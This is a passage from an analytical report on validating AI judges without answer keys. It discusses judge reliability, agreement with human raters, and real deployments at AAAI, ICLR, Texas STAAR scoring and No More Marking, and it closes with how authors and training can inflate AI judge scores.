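Here s is a text's quality, and σ<sub>k</sub> is larger for less reliable judges. If two texts are 2 points apart, a judge prefers the better one 88 percent of the time if its σ is 1, and 62 percent of the time if its σ is 4. The fitting procedure finds the values of s and σ that best explain all the verdicts, which gives less reliable judges less influence on the ranking.

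Judges with higher estimated reliability produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of about 0.90. This is largely expected, because both figures come from the same verdicts and no ranking is consistent with a cycle. More importantly, estimated reliability also correlated with agreement with human ratings, at 0.72 for summaries and 0.67 for conversations. But with only eight judges, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value close to zero. One judge, Llama 3.2 3B, was nearly random on several qualities, and a single outlier like that can have a large effect on the correlation.

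Modeling each judge's reliability separately raised the jury's average correlation with human ratings of summaries only from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. The method's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best. It can help discount a judge that is close to random, but that doesn't confirm that the others are right.

Cycles may depend more on the particular works being compared than on the judge. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four older models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them on average. When judging coherence, the models produced cycles in only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of groups. Yet 33 to 50 percent of the articles had at least one cycle, as did 67 percent for one judge's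 ratings of fluency.

This contrast is partly arithmetic, because an average of 0.8 percent already amounts to nearly one cycle for every two articles. But the cycles were also concentrated in certain articles. Mistral Small produced none on half of the articles and 17 out of a possible 20 on its worst one. Coin flips would usually produce fewer cycles than that, which its average of 4.1 percent does not show. Someone who relies on an AI judge to rank a few submissions should therefore check for cycles in those submissions rather than trust an average from a benchmark.

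What to do about a cycle is less clear. Gupta and Kumar note that cycles arise naturally when items are nearly equal, so a cycle may be a sign of a close contest. They also tried removing cycles by overruling as few verdicts as possible, which made the rankings transitive but no more accurate overall. Compared with counting wins, this method moved one judge's ranking of the eight summarizing systems one pair closer to the human ranking, moved another's one pair further away, and left two unchanged.

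### Agreement among machines, disagreement with people

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent AI judges that agree with each other also agree with people. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared the assessments with the court's reasoning and rated how comprehensive each step was.

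| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha among AI judges | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among students | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of each AI judge with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The students' ratings make this conclusion less certain. Most of the ratings were near the top of the scale, and on comprehensiveness the students were within a point of one another 87 percent of the time. Such limited variation tends to lower alpha. An alpha of 0.09 implies a reliability of roughly 0.23 for the average of three students. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks fairly respectable. The AI judges and the students also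 ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order.

Comparing the columns avoids most of this problem. The AI judges agreed with one another far more about comprehensiveness than about conciseness, but they matched the students about equally well on both. Alpha for conciseness was low partly because DeepSeek was lenient and Claude strict. Still, it would have been misleading to use agreement among the AI judges to predict which of their ratings people would share.

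*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 study, reports a much wider gap. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave each of 300 answers a mark out of 100, three times. Llama gave the same mark all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. But Llama's marks had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average mark from nine people, and Qwen's only 0.340. On writing tasks the correlations were 0.156 and 0.132, which are too low to distinguish from zero with 60 answers. The more consistent model was again less accurate, with Llama's marks off by an average of 28 points and Qwen's by 19.

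The human marks need a closer look because they agree so closely. The correlation between pairs of the nine people averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939. The median correlation between Diederich's essay readers was 0.31, and pairs of journal reviewers agree about as much. The answers being marked may explain some of the difference. GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, wrote all of them, so many were probably obvious failures, and most of the questions tested facts, mathematics, reasoning or following instructions. But such close agreement on a 100-point scale is hard to explain if nine people really worked independently on open-ended answers, a fifth of which were pieces of writing.

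If the marks are what they appear to be, noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, and the judges were bad. If the raters conferred or copied, the nine sets of marks could amount to one person's opinion. If that opinion had a reliability of 0.34, correcting for it would raise Qwen's correlation from 0.340 to about 0.58. The study is good evidence that a weak model can repeat itself almost perfectly, a finding that doesn't depend on the human marks. It is shakier evidence about how far such a model is from human judgment, and it provides little evidence about current models.

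### More than one acceptable verdict

Some researchers keep the human verdicts but drop the assumption that each work has one right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study questions on which a careful person could accept more than one response. (The final version appeared at NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.) Researchers usually make each rater pick one option and use the majority choice as the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable.

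Suppose readers judge whether the ending works in each of 100 stories, answering yes or no. For 40 stories the answer is clearly yes, for 20 it is clearly no, and for the other 40 either answer is reasonable. Most readers say no on those 40 when forced to choose, so the gold label is no.

| | Right on the 60 clear stories | Answer on the 40 open ones | Agreement with gold labels | Reasonable answers |
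|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 | Yes | 60% | 100% |
| Judge Y | 45 | No | 85% | 85% |

A researcher using gold labels would choose judge Y, which makes all the real mistakes. Judge X scores lower only because it tends to give the other answer when both are acceptable. More human ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only confirm that most readers say no when forced to choose.

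Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't generally work out from forced choices which sets of options raters find acceptable. The exception is a task with a separate option for every possible set, such as "both are reasonable" alongside yes and no. In their simulations, one rating per item from such a task was as good for selecting AI judges as three from an ordinary task. Their model assumes that raters make errors at the same rate and choose among acceptable options in the same way. Those assumptions are doubtful for literature, where a poet and a schoolteacher may lean in opposite directions.

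Guerdan and colleagues also applied the idea to five models that judged whether online comments were toxic. They report that the judge chosen by the usual method did 34 percent worse than the best one at deciding which comments to filter. Because the data contained only forced choices, they had to assume how often someone who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. When they set this probability at 0.2 or below, the usual method picked the best judge. At 0.3, it picked one that matched people's filtering decisions 55 percent of the time, while another model matched them 84 percent of the time.

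Their alternatives could fail as badly in the other direction. With the probability at zero, comparing the full sets of acceptable options selected a judge that matched 6 percent of the decisions, while the best judge matched 61 percent. Which method works better depends on how people treat open cases, which researchers can only find out by asking them. Keeping several acceptable verdicts also makes a test less demanding. In the example, the 40 open stories can't distinguish one judge from another, and a set of evenly matched poems might contain only open cases.

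### An imperfect peer

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, replace the answer key with another reviewer who may be mediocre. Their measure, GEM, scores a written review by how much it helps to predict someone else's review of the same work. If x is the review under test and y is the peer's, the score is

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the peer's complaint about a missing control group a probability of 1 percent before it reads the review under test and 8 percent after. The review makes the complaint eight times as probable, a gain of 3 bits. The average gain over many reviews estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers, which is how much one reviewer's text reveals about the other's.

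Agreement with a poor peer can still show which of two judges is better. Suppose the peer gives the right yes-or-no verdict 70 percent of the time, judge H 90 percent and judge L 80 percent. If their errors are independent, H agrees with the peer on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent of works, and L on 62 percent. The peer's mistakes shrink the gap between the judges but don't change which one ranks higher. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if one reviewer's responses are a noisier version of another's, they can't contain more information about the peer's responses, apart from errors in the language model's estimates.

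Two reviews can also resemble each other merely because they share a style or cover the same topic. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite all the reviews in a standard form first. A variant called GEM-S also gives the language model the paper's abstract, so that repeating it doesn't raise a review's score. They compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. It was slightly higher, at 0.54, when GPT-4o graded the reviews directly.

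GPT-4o's scores were easier to inflate, though. When the researchers replaced real conference reviews with ones a model had written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations and the GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. Padding reviews with meaningless sentences raised GPT-4o's scores a little and didn't raise the GEM scores. GEM therefore passed a test that a judge rewarding length would fail, and the test required no labeled reviews.

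Scoring critics by mutual information gives them no credit for noticing something true that no peer mentions. Mutual information also measures whether one verdict predicts another, not whether they agree. In theory, a critic who always disagrees with the peer is as informative as one who always agrees, although the language model would probably predict agreement and give the first critic a lower score. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the two reviewers' responses are independent for any given work. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the peer reviews, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score.

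### When judges share errors

Independence is a powerful assumption. With it, a researcher can calculate the accuracy of three judges just from how often they agree. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a well-known method of this general kind in 1979, and a simple version takes a few lines. Suppose judges 1 and 2 pick the better of two stories with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

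a<sub>12</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

This rearranges to 2a<sub>12</sub> − 1 = (2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2p<sub>2</sub> − 1). A third judge provides two more equations of the same form, and solving them gives

(2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = (2a<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2a<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2a<sub>23</sub> − 1)

If each pair of judges agrees 68 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.36, so 2p<sub>1</sub> − 1 is 0.6 and each judge is right 80 percent of the time. The square root could also be −0.6, which would make each judge right 20 percent of the time, so the researcher has to assume that the judges are better than chance. On the scripts that Ying and colleagues collected, 13 of 14 AI judges were no better than chance.

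Suppose three judges ignore quality. Each picks the longer story 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the better story is the longer one in 60 percent of pairs. Each judge is then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 percent of the time. But any two of them agree on 82 percent of pairs, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 90 percent, which is actually how often each picks the longer story.

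Adding a good judge doesn't fix this. A fourth judge who picks the better story 80 percent of the time, whatever its length, would agree with each of the others on only about 55 percent of pairs.

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge that favors length | 58% | 90% |
| The judge that favors quality | 80% | 56% |

The method ranks the judges in the wrong order, and a vote weighted by its estimates would nearly ignore the only good judge. Adding more judges who favor length would make the wrong answer look even more certain, but their majority could never be right more than 60 percent of the time. GEM would fail in the same way if the peer favored length. For simple choices like these, another judge that favors length would share about 0.32 bits of mutual information with that peer, while the judge that favors quality would share only 0.007 bits.

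Qian and colleagues' jury method can give extra weight to a consistent judge in the minority. But they acknowledge that, without ground truth, it can't distinguish a consistent majority that is correct from one that shares a bias, such as a preference for length.

The marks in the September 2026 study show how much the assumption of independence matters. The two AI judges, Qwen and Llama, correlated 0.531 with each other, and 0.340 and 0.275 respectively with the average mark of nine people. If quality were the only thing the three sets of marks had in common, each of these correlations would be the product of two correlations with quality. Solving the three equations gives a correlation with quality of 0.81 for Qwen, 0.66 for Llama and 0.42 for the human average, so a researcher who assumed independence would conclude that the human average was the worst measure of quality.

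If the human average was instead almost the same thing as quality, the two AI judges' marks should have had a correlation of only 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09, with each other, so most of what they had in common was something other than quality. The three correlations fit both accounts equally well. The mathematical questions, a fifth of the total, favor the people. Llama's marks on those questions had a correlation of just 0.03 with the people's marks, and anyone can work out the answers to see who was right, which isn't possible for the study's writing tasks.

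## What has been observed where AI judges are in use

Conferences and school systems already use automated judgments on far more works than any experiment has covered. Their records also include information that experiments rarely capture, such as complaints from authors, requests from schools for second opinions, and changes in how people write once they know what will judge their work.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

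AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review was clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI reviews were produced and what people thought of them.

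The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages, covering the problem and claims, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance of the work. It could run code to check results and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. A second model looked for problems such as offensive remarks or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the tests before launch included running the system several times on the same inputs to check its consistency.

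AAAI then invited authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee them to fill in a questionnaire about individual reviews. It received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

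| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

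Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the ratings. Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. One possible reason is that the human reviews came with ratings that could lead to a paper's rejection, while the AI review did not. This can't fully explain the difference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

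The AI reviews were worst at telling important problems from trivial ones. In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, and many people also complained of nitpicking. Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they inserted 783 faults into copies of 120 published papers. The system's final reviews identified 76 percent of the faults in correctness but only 45 percent of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53 percent, so the system detected some of these faults but left them out of the final review. Overall, it found 64 percent of the faults, compared with 43 percent for a single simple prompt. Biswas and colleagues used another model to decide whether each review had mentioned the fault, and they did not compare the system with human reviewers.

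A review can help an author even if it doesn't indicate whether the paper deserves acceptance. In the survey, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not, but only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and senior members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Because the AI gave no verdicts, the pilot couldn't test how accurate its verdicts would be.

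AAAI has kept that restriction for its 2027 conference, where people alone decide which papers to accept. Reviewers now see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should keep any errors in the AI review from spreading to the first human reviews.

### Better reviews and the same acceptance rate

In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR used AI to comment on human reviews instead of on papers. In a randomized experiment, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) divided the papers into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would receive feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

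The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6 percent of them. Reviewers in the control group revised 9.4 percent, so the feedback probably raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews because the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to every review that received feedback.

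In the discussions, authors also wrote replies that were 6 percent longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. But the conference accepted 32.3 percent of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 3 percentage points.

Clearer reviews could have led ICLR to accept some more good papers and reject an equal number of additional bad ones without changing the acceptance rate. To find out whether this happened, ICLR would have needed something to compare its decisions with, such as a second committee's decisions or the papers' later influence.

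### When the AI reviewer's score counts

Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, used AI scores to decide which submissions human experts would review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes how three AI reviewers scored 253 submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to the experts, who didn't see the AI reviews. They accepted 48 and rejected 31, or 39 percent of the papers the AI judges had passed. It would be more worrying if the AI judges had rejected good papers, but the experts never saw the other 174. Sending them a random sample of those papers would have provided an estimate of how many good ones the AI judges had rejected.

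At ICLR 2026, AI scores entered the process through reviewers who submitted AI-generated reviews. A detector classified 21 percent of the conference's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance for the 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 percent of the time.

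This comparison gives the human scores an advantage. Most reviews were human, so the human average for a paper usually combined more reviews and was less noisy. The decision-makers also read the reviews, and may have given less weight to ones that looked machine-written. The gap is evidence that AI scores predict committee decisions less well than human scores do, but it doesn't show that they are a worse measure of research quality.

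*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, reports a figure of 78 percent for AI scores at a conference that used the platform. The pool included both human-written and AI-generated papers, and the latter tended to score lower. A more varied pool would make the decisions easier to predict, so the higher figure may not mean that the AI reviewers were better.

Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. They had AI systems review 60 of the ICLR papers and measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. The measure reflects style as well as content, but the gap grew when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. Cortes and Lawrence's argument for letting reviewers make different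 mistakes applies here. If a conference replaced three people with three copies of one AI reviewer, it would get more agreement and probably fewer distinct criticisms.

### State examinations in Texas

Texas has used automated scoring for most written answers in its state tests (STAAR) since December 2023. The scoring engine is a set of statistical models trained to reproduce human scores from features of the writing. It isn't an AI judge in the sense used so far, which is a general-purpose language model that follows instructions. But Texas also has to check judgments that have no answer key, and it has published unusually detailed results.

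In spring 2024, the engine scored 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions, including 3.2 million essays. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* sets out the rules for sending essays to people:

- About 9 percent went to human readers at random, as a check on the engine.
- Another 3.7 percent went because something about them was unusual, such as many unfamiliar words or a high score for a very short answer.
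- A further 16.5 percent went because the engine had low confidence that its score would match a human's.

The human readers didn't see the engine's score, and their score became the final one. Essays that had eight words or fewer, or were mostly copied from the question or reading passage, received a zero without human review.

Each essay gets one score for ideas and one for conventions such as grammar. The table gives the range of weighted kappas across both scores and eight grades.

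| Weighted kappa | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and final human score | 0.81–0.92 | 0.38–0.76 |
| One human reader and another | 0.67–0.84 | 0.32–0.64 |
| One of the engine's models and one human reader | 0.67–0.87 | 0.25–0.63 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others because the final score usually adds two readers' marks and so contains less noise. In the other two rows, the engine's models agree with a reader about as well as a second reader does. The low-confidence rule also works as intended, since it picks out essays on which the engine and the final human score agree much less. Human readers disagree more about these essays too, so sending one to a person doesn't guarantee a dependable score. The rule also wouldn't catch a prejudice that the engine had learned from its human readers, because the engine's confidence is a prediction that its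 score will match theirs, and a score that reflects a shared prejudice would match.

School districts challenged the results anyway. In 2024 the Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45 to 50 percent of students, depending on the grade, were scoring zero on written answers. The state told the Dallas Observer that the likely cause was a change in the rubric rather than automated scoring. The random sample partly supports the state, because the engine's average essay scores that spring were within a tenth of a standard deviation of human scores.

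Districts can ask for a human to rescore an answer. In 2025, more than a third of the exams that Dallas submitted received higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In Arlington, the superintendent said that scores rose on 25 percent of the tests submitted for grades 3 to 8, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Six Arlington schools got a better letter grade from the state after an appeal, and CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that the ratings of 38 more rose by less than a full grade.

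These figures don't give the engine's error rate, because districts chose which exams to submit. Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results* says staff looked for scores that didn't fit a student's classroom work. Any search for scores that look too low will turn up many that are low by chance, and those tend to rise when someone marks them again. Rescoring essays marked by humans would have a similar effect. In the 2024 random sample, two human readers gave different scores for ideas or for conventions between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. If half of those differences were increases, a second reading would raise 13 to 20 percent of the scores even on essays picked at random. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told the Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results were a cause for concern but not decisive evidence against automated scoring. He worried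 more that people would stop checking the engine over time.

From December 2025, Texas automatically rescores essays, without a district's request, when a student is one point short of the next performance level, starting with high-school exams, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This focuses rescoring on students for whom a small error matters most. But it corrects errors in only one direction, because Texas doesn't automatically rescore essays by students who passed by a single point, so it will raise the pass rate even if the engine is no harsher than human scorers. A state law requires human rescoring of certain tests from the 2027–28 school year.

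### Comparing pupils' writing in pairs

The British company No More Marking sells schools comparative judgment, which uses a statistical model to turn many pairwise choices between pieces of writing into a scale. When the company first asked language models to mark each piece separately, they made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with teachers (No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*). Asking them to compare pieces worked much better. The company's first large trial, in 2025, covered 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 from 44 schools (No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?*). By February 2026 it had used AI to judge nearly half a million pieces.

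The company recommends that AI make 90 percent of the comparisons and teachers the other 10 percent, so that a person sees every piece twice. Research Schools Network, an English network that promotes evidence in teaching, reports that the AI agreed with human decisions 80 to 85 percent of the time in English trials and 77 percent in history. It describes the AI as more consistent than people, but its figure for teachers in English is higher, at 85 to 90 percent. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so 82 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64. Agreement in any set of comparisons also depends on how different the pieces are.

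The human comparisons are more useful for checking the AI than for checking one child's result. If each piece appears in about 20 comparisons, as the company's figures imply, there is one human comparison for every pupil. A trial of 5,000 pupils would be enough to estimate how often the AI and the human judges agree to within about a percentage point. In a class of 30, chance alone could move that rate by 14 points, so a teacher would be unlikely to notice if the AI did badly on that class.

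No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) says the company has not yet found a major disagreement in which it thinks the AI judged wrongly. It traces the remaining errors to the earlier step of transcribing the pupils' handwriting, when AI sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that wasn't there. This is a serious fault in a test of writing, and repeated judging can't reveal it because every comparison uses the same improved transcript. But transcription also stops judges from favoring neat handwriting, a bias that Research Schools Network says caused the biggest human errors in the trials.

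The company is assessing its own product, and deciding who was right in a disagreement is also a judgment of quality. It says that cheap models let it have writing judged many times, which removes inconsistent and biased judgments. Repeating the judgments with the same AI will remove only the inconsistent ones. One customer commented on the post that their school was considering limiting AI to half of the judgments for its youngest writers. That would expose more transcription errors, and the teachers had also missed reading their pupils' work.

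### When people write for the judge

Most validity studies test an AI judge on works by people who weren't trying to score well with it. Once the scores have consequences, authors and developers have a reason to find out what raises them, and the scores may no longer correlate with quality as they did before.

Suppose an AI judge's score for a story is its quality plus its ornateness. The two are unrelated, and at first their standard deviations across stories are 1 for quality and 0.5 for ornateness. The score then has a correlation of 1/√(1² + 0.5²), or 0.89, with quality. Some writers, but not all, then learn that ornate prose scores well, which raises the standard deviation of ornateness to 2. The correlation drops to 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45, although the judge hasn't changed and a rerun would still give the same scores. If every writer had instead added the same amount of ornament, the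 ranking would be as accurate as before, but all the stories would be more ornate.

Training a model on a judge's scores applies this pressure directly, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Selecting models by their scores applies it too. Public leaderboards for creative writing rank language models by an AI judge's verdicts on their stories. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and releases the one the judge likes best has selected partly for quality and partly for the judge's other preferences. If the two vary equally between versions, only about half of the winner's lead will come from quality. New readers only weakly preferred the stories that LitBench's trained judge favored, which suggests that the share can be smaller still. A leaderboard can reduce known biases by limiting length and showing each pair in both orders. It would need readers' opinions of the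 current top models to detect a bias that nobody has thought of, because agreement measured on last year's models may no longer apply.

Baumann and colleagues measured the effect on research papers by having a language model rewrite the 60 ICLR papers, changing the presentation but not the science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, too consistently to be chance. The rewritten papers also became 6.5 percent more similar to one another, as one would expect if the judge rewards a particular style. Clearer writing helps readers, so part of the increase might be deserved in a score for presentation, but not in a score that people use to decide which research is best.

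Outside such an experiment, it is hard to tell a better paper from one that suits the judge better. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe an automated system that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. The system also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper may well have improved, but the score doesn't measure by how much. On the AiraXiv platform, revised papers generally scored higher than first versions. *AiraXiv* takes this as a sign that authors made good use of the AI's feedback. They might also have learned what the AI reviewer scores highly, and some scores would have risen on a rerun without any edits, as they did in *Review Arcade*.

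An English teacher in Austin told the Austin Chronicle that some colleagues use AI to score practice essays because a similar system will score the real ones. AAAI keeps the exact instructions for its AI review system secret to make it harder for authors to tailor their papers to it, although authors can still learn from the reviews they receive.

Texas has a more direct safeguard. During each round of tests, it retrains the engine on newly written essays that human readers have scored, and it compares the engine's scores with theirs throughout. If students began writing in a way that the engine scored too highly, the random sample would show its scores rising above the human ones, unless the new style impressed the human readers just as much.
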